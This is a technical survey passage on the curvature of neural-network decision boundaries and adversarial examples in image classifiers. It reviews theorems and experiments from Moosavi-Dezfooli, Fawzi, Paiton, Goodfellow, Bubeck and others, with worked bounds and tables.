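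Franceschi and colleagues also covered noise distributed differently over the pixels. For noise drawn uniformly within a limit on each coordinate, with margins measured in the maximum norm, the factor is $\lVert w \rVert_1/\lVert w \rVert_2$, where $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries and $\lVert w \rVert_2$ is its length. The factor is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ if $w$ is random, but 1 if the classifier uses only one pixel, in which case a high-dimensional input gives no protection from this noise.

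Their estimate closely matched measurements on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-19. They defined the noise level as the one that changes the network's answer 1.5% of the time. They also used the estimate to predict how coarsely they could round pixel values without changing the answer. The prediction was a good approximation on 8,000 images, and most images kept their label with only about 3 bits per value.

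### A bound from the slope and curvature of the loss

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019) give a theorem implying that, other things being equal, higher curvature of the loss at the input means a shorter adversarial perturbation. This seems to contradict the independence of curvature and margin, but that independence concerns the curvature of the decision boundary.

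Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss of a correctly classified input, and let $t$ be the loss at which the answer changes, which is $\log 2$ for the logistic loss. Write $c = t - \ell(x)$ for the gap, $g$ for the gradient of the loss at $x$, $\nu$ for the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian and $u$ for the corresponding unit eigenvector. The theorem assumes that $\nu$ is not negative and replaces the loss by its quadratic approximation around $x$:

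$$\ell(x + p) \approx \ell(x) + g^{\top}p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp.$$

If $r^*$ is the shortest perturbation $p$ that raises this approximate loss to $t$, then

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}} - 1\right) \;\le\; \lVert r^*\rVert \;\le\; \frac{|g^{\top}u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{(g^{\top}u)^2}} - 1\right).$$

A perturbation of length $\alpha$ can raise the approximate loss by at most $\lVert g\rVert\alpha + \nu\alpha^2/2$. This has to be at least $c$, and solving the quadratic inequality for $\alpha$ gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from moving along $u$ or $-u$, whichever raises the loss, until the loss reaches $t$.

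With a gradient of length 1 and a gap of 1, the lower bound is $(\sqrt{1 + 2\nu} - 1)/\nu$. The table also gives the upper bound for $|g^{\top}u| = 0.5$, with limiting values in the first row.

| Loss curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The same theorem gives a simpler lower bound, $c/\lVert g\rVert - 2\nu c^2/\lVert g\rVert^3$, which is useful only for small curvatures. At $\nu = 4$ it gives −7, which doesn't constrain a length because lengths are never negative.

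The two bounds coincide if the gradient points along $u$. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and $u$ was 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. For two random directions it would be about 0.02.

### Why the bound does not contradict the wave

The theorem applies to comparisons between inputs with the same gradient and gap but different loss curvatures, a condition Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state explicitly. Two networks will generally differ in all three quantities, so the one with more loss curvature can still have the larger margin. For example, a gradient of 1, a gap of 1 and no curvature give a lower bound of 1. Raising both the curvature and the gap to 4 increases the bound to $(\sqrt{33} - 1)/4 \approx 1.19$.

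The curvature in the theorem also doesn't have to involve any bending of the boundary. When $u$ points along the gradient, $\nu$ measures how quickly the loss steepens on the way to the boundary, whereas the boundary bends in directions perpendicular to the gradient at the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues illustrate their theorem with curves over a one-dimensional input, where the boundary is a single point and can't bend.

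Even the lower bound may not hold for the true margin, because it applies to the quadratic approximation. For example, a linear score $f$ with a gradient of length 1 has a flat boundary, and the margin is 1 at an input where $f = 1$. With the logistic loss, the gradient there has length 0.27, the curvature is 0.20 and the gap is 0.38, which gives a "lower bound" of 1.03, slightly above the true margin. Multiplying the score by 10 leaves the boundary and the margin unchanged but raises the bound to 17.4. The loss is nearly flat at such a confidently classified input, so a quadratic approximation there misses the steep rise closer to the boundary. Measuring the Hessian with finite differences, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do, may reduce the error but doesn't guarantee a valid bound.

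The quadratic approximation can also underestimate the margin. One example is the wave with loss $-f$, where $f(x, y) = y - 0.01\sin(100x)$, at an input one unit above the axis and directly over a trough. There the gradient has length 1, the gap is 1.01 and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 100. The approximation predicts an adversarial perturbation of length 0.14 because it extends the loss's upward bend indefinitely to either side. The loss actually turns down again after a sideways step of 0.03, and the margin is about 0.99.

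Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive a related bound that does apply to the true margin. They replace the curvature with $\omega(\varepsilon)$, the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation when the input moves by up to $\varepsilon$. No perturbation shorter than $\varepsilon$ can succeed if

$$c \;\ge\; \lVert g\rVert\,\varepsilon + \omega(\varepsilon).$$

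Setting $\omega(\varepsilon) = \nu\varepsilon^2/2$ gives the same lower bound as before, but now $\nu$ must bound the curvature at every input, not just at $x$. The lower bound also holds for ReLU networks, despite their folds. Finlay and Oberman can only estimate $\omega$ by sampling, so the numbers they compute are not strict guarantees either.

They stress that a small gradient does not help if the gap shrinks with it. Defensive distillation, for example, can reduce the gradient by making the network's output probabilities more equal, but this also brings every input's loss closer to the threshold. Finlay and Oberman's loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the gap, the gradient and $\omega$ by the same constant, so their bound does not change. This avoids the problem that raised the bound for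 the logistic loss from 1.03 to 17.4.

Other researchers obtain strict guarantees by proving an upper limit on the second derivatives. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does this for networks with differentiable activations, and uses the limit to compute a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the limit layer by layer, which makes the method easier to apply to larger networks. These guarantees depend on the gap and the gradient as well as the curvature. Both groups also penalise curvature during training, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do. A later section examines whether such penalties make networks more robust.

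## How curved are the boundaries of trained image classifiers?

Near ordinary images, the boundaries of trained image classifiers are almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Studies published between 2017 and 2026 agree on this, although they used different networks and formulas. The evidence on which way the boundaries bend is weaker. None of these studies varied network size while keeping everything else fixed.

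### Flat in most directions

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), which circulated in 2017 as *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 validation images, they computed the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point, then averaged the sorted values over the images. On both networks, the large majority of the 3,071 curvatures were close to zero, and the rest were noticeably positive or negative.

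The boundary curves along many of the same directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the directions of greatest curvature at boundary points near 100 training images and extracted the directions that these points had in common. Near 1,000 unseen images, LeNet's boundary was several times as curved along the leading shared directions as along random ones. The shared directions look like small patches of stripes when displayed as pictures.

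The shared directions also matter for adversarial attacks. The first 200 span a subspace with 6.5% of the input dimensions, so a random perturbation has a component in it of about 0.25 times the perturbation's length. This ratio was 0.64 for adversarial perturbations on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN, but only about 0.10 for the difference between two images. Noise inside the subspace changed many more of LeNet's predictions than equally large noise outside it.

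Even so, the subspace contains only part of a typical adversarial perturbation. That part has 0.64 of the perturbation's length, or about 41% of its squared length. Because the squared lengths of perpendicular components add up to the total, the other 59% lies in directions that Fawzi and colleagues describe as nearly flat.

### Which way do they bend?

The negative bias in curvature means that the boundary tends to bulge towards natural images. According to the 2017 preprint, the average principal curvature was negative near 97% of natural images for LeNet and 94% for NiN. Near adversarially perturbed images, it was positive in 96% of cases for LeNet and 93% for NiN.

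The preprint's table has all these signs reversed, which may only be a difference in convention. The preprint's curvature formula has no minus sign, so if the score difference is the score of the image's own class minus that of the other class, positive values mean that the boundary bends away from the image.

The results for perturbed images add little independent evidence, because a minimal adversarial perturbation leaves the image just across the boundary, and seen from there the same piece of boundary bends the opposite way. The preprint uses this reversal to detect attacks by estimating the average curvature around an image and checking its sign. On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for the GoogLeNet network. It was less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times as long, because they moved the image further from the boundary.

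Separate evidence indicates that the boundaries have negative curvature somewhere. Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths between ImageNet images that a network assigns to the same class. In every case they found a nearly straight path that stayed within the class, which suggests that each class forms one connected region. If such a region had no negative curvature on its boundary, it would be convex, and any weighted average of its images would also belong to it. They found that averages of two images stayed in the region about 80% of the time, but averages of five or more usually did not.

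That experiment doesn't show that the negative curvature is near images, but measuring at the nearest boundary point gives a reason to expect it there, because that point tends to be where the boundary bulges towards the image. The wave in the previous section bends equally in both directions, yet the nearest point was always on or near a crest, where the curvature is negative. A negative bias at the nearest points therefore doesn't imply one over the whole boundary.

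### One perturbation that fools a network on many images

A single small "universal" perturbation can fool a classifier on most images, which is surprising because ordinary adversarial perturbations are tailored to one image. In *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2018, preprint 2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute these perturbations to directions of positive boundary curvature that are shared across images.

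They first consider flat boundaries. A two-class linear classifier has one normal direction, and a long enough step along it carries every image of one class across the boundary. The same step carries images of the other class further away, so it fools the network on only half the images if the classes are balanced. With more classes, the boundaries have several normals. If these all lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace and every margin is 1, some vector $v$ of length at most

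$$\frac{\sqrt{em}}{\delta}$$

changes the answer for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the images, when one may add either $v$ or $-v$ to each image. For a linear classifier with ten classes, $m$ is 9, and the bound is about 10 margins for half the images and 49 for nine in ten. In deep networks the normals spread over many more dimensions, which makes the bound too large to explain the universal perturbations that researchers have found.

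Positive curvature makes small universal perturbations easier to find. Suppose that, in some slice through an image, the boundary lies inside a circle of radius $R$ that touches it at the nearest point and curves around the image. If the margin is $r$, a sideways step of

$$\sqrt{2Rr - r^2}$$

reaches the circle, so it must have met the boundary by then. For $R = 50r$, this is about 10 margins. A random direction with a flat boundary needs something like 55 on CIFAR-10. A step of the same length in the opposite direction works too, since the circle is symmetric. If the boundary bends this way near most images along the same direction, one vector can fool the network on all of them.

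Their theorem covers random vectors from an $m$-dimensional subspace in which most directions have positive curvature. With all margins equal to 1, it gives a universal perturbation of length at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

The perturbation fools the network on all but a fraction $\delta + \beta$ of the images, where $\beta$ bounds the share of directions in the subspace that lack the required curvature. The proof omits the factor of one half from the second-order Taylor term, so $\kappa$ has to be half the ordinary curvature. For a radius of curvature of 50 margins, $\kappa$ is 0.01. With $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 34 margins.

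To test this on LeNet, they averaged the projected Hessians at the boundary points near 100 CIFAR-10 images and took the subspace spanned by the directions with the largest positive average curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was positively curved on average in this subspace, provided the subspace had few enough dimensions. They then drew random vectors from it, each a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. Adding these vectors changed the network's answer for nearly 85% of the validation images. An earlier algorithm changes about as many answers but needs at least 2,000 training images. Vectors drawn from a subspace of boundary normals were less effective.

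Different networks partly share the curved subspace. The leading directions for LeNet and NiN lie close together, and a direction found on one ImageNet network usually had positive curvature on another. This helps explain why universal perturbations often transfer between networks. The subspace also contains many nearly unrelated universal perturbations, so retraining a network on a few of them does little to protect it from the rest.

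### How can the average be negative?

A boundary can have shared directions of positive curvature and still have negative average curvature. For example, if 20 principal curvatures are $+1$ and the other 3,051 are $-0.01$, the average is about $-0.003$, but an attacker can still use the 20 directions where the boundary bends around the image.

Directions of negative curvature can also carry information about the class. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr averaged the Hessian over boundary points between one chosen class and all the others. Moving images forwards or backwards along the most positively curved directions made the network assign them to the chosen class. For example, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer made one network classify it as a frog. Moving images along the most negatively curved directions took them out of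 the chosen class, while moving them along flat directions had almost no effect.

The networks also relied on the curved directions for ordinary classification. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the images' components along a fairly small number of strongly curved directions, accuracy often stayed close to its original level. Positively and negatively curved directions worked about equally well.

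It is less clear that curvature itself makes these directions useful to an attacker. Jetley and colleagues obtained similar results without using second derivatives, by stacking many adversarial perturbations and extracting their main directions. The scores are steep as well as curved along these directions, so the slope could explain their usefulness. The universal-perturbation experiment is better evidence for curvature because it compares a subspace chosen using curvature with one chosen using the boundary's normals, but it covers only one small network.

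### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues published the most detailed measurements in November 2026. The experiments are older than that, since an earlier version circulated in September 2021 and the adversarially trained networks follow designs from 2019 and 2020. The team compared a ResNet-50 with the much larger WideResNet-70-16, each with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The distance measurements use 100 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classify correctly.

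Their search, described in the previous section, found 50 perpendicular directions around each of these images. For each new perturbation $\delta_m$, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}(x + \delta_m)} + c\,\lVert \delta_m \rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and the program tunes the weight $c$ as it runs. The perturbed image must be misclassified, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and $\delta_m$ must be orthogonal to all the earlier perturbations.

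Earlier researchers often clipped the image afterwards to enforce the pixel limits, but clipping changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues applied an earlier method to 100 MNIST images, no two vectors were exactly orthogonal after clipping. Counts of adversarial directions from such methods are therefore unreliable.

The paper gives accuracies for several perturbation lengths along the first ten directions. Dividing these by the accuracy on clean images gives the number of images whose boundary lies within each distance. The table shows these numbers for ResNet-50.

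| Training and distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, within 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Standard, within 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial, within 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial, within 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

The median distance in the first direction is slightly above 0.1 after standard training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. In both cases, the distance grows slowly from one direction to the next. The perturbations become visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the 50th for the network with standard training.

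Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace to measure the distance to the boundary between the directions they had found. The boundary was usually only slightly further away, though occasionally much further. For one image, the average distance in the full 50-dimensional subspace was 0.093. If the boundary were flat, a typical random direction in such a subspace would reach it at about seven times the margin, so the margin would be only about 0.013. They conclude that adversarial examples occupy large, continuous regions rather than resulting from thin spikes in the boundary.

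The averages understate the distance to the boundary because they exclude directions in which it lies beyond the permitted pixel values. They include as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the network with standard training and as few as 60% for the one with adversarial training.

The search is also greedy and approximate. An exact search would never find a shorter perturbation at a later step, because each step has fewer directions to choose from. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under perturbations of length 6 fell from 54.54% along the ninth direction to 40.74% along the tenth. Either the search missed closer boundary points, or the later figures cover fewer images. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the MNIST images.

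### Curvature along adversarial directions

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the CIFAR-10 images, using the first ten directions for each. They report that the networks' smooth activation function had little effect on accuracy, but the curvature results may not carry over exactly to ReLU networks.

The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of a matrix $s$ called the shape operator. To measure curvature within a subspace, they computed the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix

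$$P s P^{\top},$$

where the rows of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. This matrix describes how the boundary bends in those directions alone. Its eigenvalues always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $s$.

The boundary was much more curved in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones. The flatness in random subspaces is unsurprising, since a boundary can look flat there even if it curves sharply in a few directions. But the comparison also shows that the adversarial directions line up with the curved ones, as Fawzi and colleagues had found by a different method.

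Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. After standard training, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative, both over all directions and within the adversarial subspaces. Boundary points between two unmodified test images had smaller mean curvatures than points between an image and its adversarial examples. This fits the earlier suggestion that the nearest boundary points tend to lie on bulges.

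A boundary can curve away from an image at the points nearest to it (negative curvature) and still be close in 50 perpendicular directions, if it bends around the image elsewhere. Without that bending, the boundary should be hard to reach sideways. Similarly, someone in the middle of a square room has a wall close by in four directions, even if every wall bulges inwards. The walls bend around the person only at the corners, which are further away than the nearest points of the walls. Class regions may have a similar shape, with most of the positive curvature between the points where Paiton and colleagues measured curvature.

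There are too few neighbouring classes for each wall to belong to a different one (see the previous section). For images of cars, the classes along the 50 directions had an entropy of 1.01, equivalent to at most about three equally common classes.

### How reliable are the formulas?

Paiton and colleagues tested their formula and two earlier ones on spheres, where every principal curvature equals one over the radius. Their own formula was accurate to within rounding error. As an earlier section explained, the formula from Poole and colleagues fails this test only because Paiton and colleagues count an extra zero eigenvalue.

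The other formula appears in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis and in the 2017 preprint. It uses $I - \nabla F\, \nabla F^{\top}$ as a projection, which is correct only if the gradient has length one. Paiton and colleagues report that the formula has an average error of 150,000 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the correct curvature is 0.1.

Most of that error seems to come from a programming mistake in the comparison. When truncated to two digits, all nine errors in their table match those a program would produce if it subtracted the squared length of the gradient from every entry of the identity matrix, instead of subtracting the matrix $\nabla F\, \nabla F^{\top}$. Without this mistake, the average error in the same example would be about 1,600, all of it from the direction of the gradient, and the nine true curvatures would be correct. For a real network, an unscaled gradient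 would distort the other curvatures too. The 2017 measurements are sound if the researchers scaled the gradient to length one, but the papers don't say whether they did.

Paiton and colleagues solve the boundary equation for one coordinate, so that the boundary becomes the graph of a function $g$. Their expression for the second derivatives of $g$ has the wrong index in one mixed term. Testing the formula on a sphere doesn't reveal this mistake, because the sphere's score has no mixed second derivatives. The mistake has no effect if one first rotates the coordinates so that the last axis points along the gradient, and Paiton and colleagues do suggest a rotation for numerical stability.

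The sign of the curvature is harder to settle. The function $g$ is the same whichever class's score comes first, and the printed formula gives $+1/R$ at the top of a sphere and $-1/R$ at the bottom. Paiton and colleagues state that positive curvature means bending around the image, but their derivation omits the step that would guarantee this, though their code may well include it. Given this gap and the reversed table in the 2017 preprint, the negative bias is less certain than the flatness in most directions, which doesn't depend on the sign.

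### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from images and makes it less curved. Paiton and colleagues suggest in their abstract that it reduces these distances, but the distances increase in their data. The flattening was strongest near images and within adversarial subspaces. The training methods differed less in random subspaces, as one would expect if the boundary there was nearly flat to begin with.

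In an earlier study of adversarial training, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took conventionally trained ResNet-18s and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or 10 passes through SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In plots of random slices, the boundaries became flatter and moved further from the images. Their numerical measurements, made on 100 test images, were of the loss's curvature, which also fell sharply.

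Comparing one-step and 20-step attacks gives indirect evidence of the same change. A one-step attack follows the gradient of the loss once and works well if the loss is nearly linear, whereas a 20-step attack can follow a curved loss surface. Before the extra training, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step attack and 0.2% under the 20-step attack. Afterwards, its accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9%, so using 20 steps instead of one lowered accuracy much less.

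Adversarial training could lower a boundary's curvature without making its shape flatter. The ResNet-50's margins grew by a factor of very roughly eight, which would divide the curvature by eight even if the shape stayed the same, and Paiton and colleagues don't correct for this. They describe a positive correlation between curvature and vulnerability, but adversarial training changes both at once, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other.

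### Larger networks and larger images

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture does. After standard training, the two architectures had similar boundary distances. After adversarial training, the WideResNet's boundary was somewhat further away, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The curvature profiles were also largely consistent between architectures, although the WideResNet's were based on only 10 images, with eight directions each.

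The WideResNet has roughly ten times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, yet these results give no sign that its boundary is much more curved. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the networks also differ in depth, design and training settings. Both are also far larger than needed to fit CIFAR-10, so the comparison provides no evidence about networks near the interpolation threshold. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues trained each type of network from five random starting points, and perturbation lengths varied less between these runs than between images.

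Finding every principal curvature takes much more computation for larger images. The Hessian for a 224 × 224 colour image has about 23 billion entries, roughly 2,400 times as many as for a CIFAR-10 image, so researchers have to estimate averages or test flatness indirectly.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) provides an indirect test on ImageNet. The study attacked a ResNet-50 but allowed changes to only $m$ randomly chosen coordinates out of $d$. The success rate depended on the size limit $\epsilon$ and the number of coordinates through the single quantity

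$$\epsilon\left(\frac{m}{d}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $p > 1$ specifies the norm that limits the perturbation. In the Euclidean norm, $p$ and $q$ are both 2, so an attacker restricted to a tenth of the coordinates needs a limit about 3.2 times as large for the same success rate. In the maximum norm, the factor is 10. A simple linear model, whose boundary is flat, gives the same formula. A few strongly curved directions could still exist, since attacks on random sets of coordinates are a poor way to find them.

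## Can adversarial examples arise without a curved boundary?

A flat boundary produces adversarial examples if it passes close enough to the data. An earlier section described a task in which every accurate flat boundary must pass this close, but networks also form boundaries close to the data when more distant ones exist. Explanations for this involve the high dimension of the input, how training works, or where the data lie. None of them requires a highly curved boundary, and according to the oldest, more nonlinearity would make networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples.

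### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, enough for a CIFAR-10 image, and weights of +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each input by 8/255, about 0.03, in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

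$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

With random signs, the typical shift would be only 0.017. The total shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays the same.

A shift of 0.96 can change the answer only if the score is smaller than 0.96 in magnitude. Suppose pixel values, measured from mid-grey, have a typical size of 0.25 and signs unrelated to the weights. The typical score is then $0.01 \times 0.25 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.14$, and a change of just over 1/255 per input can flip its sign. But if every pixel had the same sign as its weight, the score would be 7.68, and flipping it would take a change of 0.25 per input. High dimension therefore makes a linear classifier fragile only if its weights are poorly aligned with the images.

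Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which uses the sign of the gradient to change each component of the input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. One model they attacked was a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error rate rose to 99%. This classifier's boundary is flat, so curvature can't be the cause. However, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of up to 7, far more than the tiny perturbations that fool deep networks on colour images.

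The attack also works on deep networks. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 images, and an invisible change of 0.007 per pixel made GoogLeNet misclassify an ImageNet picture. Goodfellow and colleagues take the success of such a crude method as evidence that the networks are nearly linear. This evidence is incomplete because more careful attacks can do much better, as the comparison of one-step and 20-step attacks in the previous section showed.

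The linear account predicts the opposite of the curvature account. Goodfellow and colleagues expected more nonlinear models to resist attacks better, and reported that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near a centre, were less vulnerable. Paiton and colleagues' 2026 measurements do not fit this prediction well, since adversarial training made boundaries flatter as well as more distant.

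### Why random networks are easy to fool

A network with random weights resembles the poorly aligned linear classifier. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that most such networks have adversarial examples close to most inputs, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, then showed that wide networks have them too. They study one hidden layer of $k$ units,

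$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\, \psi(w_i \cdot x),$$

where each $a_i$ is +1 or −1 at random and the entries of $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The input has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The table gives typical values for ReLU units.

| Quantity | Growth with dimension $d$ | Value for $d = 3072$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | $\sqrt d$ | 55 |
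| Size of the score | constant | 0.71 |
| Length of the gradient | constant | 0.71 |
| Score divided by gradient | constant | 1 |

The input vector is long but nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so its score is small. A step of length about 1 along the gradient is enough to reach the boundary, and this step is less than a fiftieth of the input's length.

This estimate assumes that the gradient barely changes along the step. If the score were linear, a step of length $2|f|/\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ against the gradient would take the score from $f$ to $-f$. Let $\rho$ be the largest change in the gradient within that distance of the starting point, as a fraction of the gradient's norm at the starting point. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the actual score after the step differs from $-f$ by at most $2\rho|f|$, so the sign must flip if $\rho$ is below one half.

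For smooth activations and a wide hidden layer, the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the score are at most about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, ignoring logarithmic factors. A step of length 2 therefore hardly changes the gradient. The score may be complicated over distances comparable to $\sqrt d$, but it is almost linear over much shorter ones.

The same bound shows that the boundary is nearly flat. Its curvature is the projected Hessian divided by the gradient's length, so its radius of curvature is at least of order $\sqrt d$, while the margin is of order 1. If the number of hidden units $k$ is smaller than the number of inputs $d$, the bound on the Hessian is about $1/\sqrt k$ instead. Widening a narrow network lowers the upper bound on the boundary's curvature without changing the typical margin, so extra parameters don't cause adversarial examples in these networks by adding curvature.

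### Does crossing many folds refute the linear account?

A ReLU network's score is not exactly linear, because its gradient changes abruptly wherever two linear pieces meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples on trained networks by counting the linear pieces between an image and an adversarial version of it. It found many pieces, packed more densely along the attack's direction than along random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

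The test rules out exact linearity, but a network can have many small folds without its gradient changing much. In the random ReLU network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 units, a step of length 1 in a typical direction switches about 57 units on or off but changes the gradient by only about 11% of its length. A single-step attack can still work when the gradient changes by up to 50%.

Near-linearity can also produce universal perturbations. Bubeck and colleagues note that for ReLU units, their proof would work with a step along $\sum_i a_i w_i$, which doesn't depend on the input. A step in this direction changes the score by about half the step's length, so a typical input needs a step of 1.4 instead of 1. The attacker has to add the vector for inputs of one class and subtract it for the other. Universal perturbations therefore don't require the shared positive curvature discussed in the previous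 section, although it is another possible source of them.

### How wide can the networks be?

Later theorems cover more kinds of random network. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed depth. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width by proving near-linearity only along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses. Most recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) showed that a single gradient step also produces adversarial examples for random convolutional networks.

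| Result | Networks | Condition on width |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth activation, one hidden layer | Less than exponential in $d$ |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | From about $d\log^2 d$ to about $\exp(d^{0.24})$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest |
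| Montanari and Wu | General activations, fully connected | Grows with $d$, no upper limit |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Smooth activation, convolutional, fixed depth | Number of channels must not rise too much between layers |

In all of these results, the perturbation is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, or slightly more. Changing the sign of a linear score with random weights typically takes a perturbation of the same order, so random networks are about as fragile as random flat boundaries.

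The constants in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem grow exponentially with depth, so the theorem is compatible with deep random networks having highly curved boundaries. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the depth grows as a power of $d$, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and therefore has hardly any decision boundary.

Training could change this, but a small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that some of the fragility remains. They trained networks of two to eight layers, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, to tell even digits from odd ones. The images, as vectors, had length 28, so the predicted scale of the perturbation was 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, Daniely and Schacham found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units.

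### Training that barely moves the weights

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to lazy training, in which a trained network's weights stay close to their random starting values. A very wide network can fit its data this way because many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the score. If none of the $m$ hidden units moves its weights by more than about $1/\sqrt m$, the gradient with respect to the input stays large and nearly constant.

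By the theorem, a single gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ from an input of length 1 flips the network's answer with high probability. This holds for every network in the lazy regime, regardless of training method, so adversarial training cannot help unless it moves the weights further than this regime allows.

The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$, up to constants. If those constants are 1, no width satisfies both limits until the input has about 3 million coordinates, so the theorem does not cover CIFAR-10. In experiments, however, Wang and colleagues found a sharp drop in accuracy at perturbations of about $1/\sqrt d$. They also found that networks became more robust when the weights could move further. Lazy training may therefore produce less robust networks than ordinary training, which can change a network greatly. In the MNIST1D networks described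 earlier, for example, ordinary training made the steepest slope at least 40 times as large.

### A robust network exists, but training misses it

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study training that runs until the loss approaches zero. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that if such a network fits all its examples, its weights approach a particular direction. This direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem

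$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i; \theta) \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 according to the class. Researchers call this margin maximisation, but it makes the weights small relative to the scores, which need not make the distance to the boundary large.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with $d$ examples, half in each class, placed one along each coordinate axis at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Their robust network has one unit per example, which computes $\max(0,\, 2x_j/\sqrt d - 1)$ and raises or lowers the score for the positive class. Each unit is active on its own example and well below its threshold on all the others. A second network uses $\max(0,\, x_j/\sqrt d)$ instead. It gives every example the same score as the first network, with smaller weights and no offsets. But each example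 now lies exactly at the threshold of all the other units, so a small step can activate half of them at once.

With 3,072 inputs, the smallest margins are as follows.

| Classifier | Smallest margin |
|---|---|
| Best possible flat boundary | 1 |
| Network with the smaller weights | 1.4 |
| Robust network | 27.7 |

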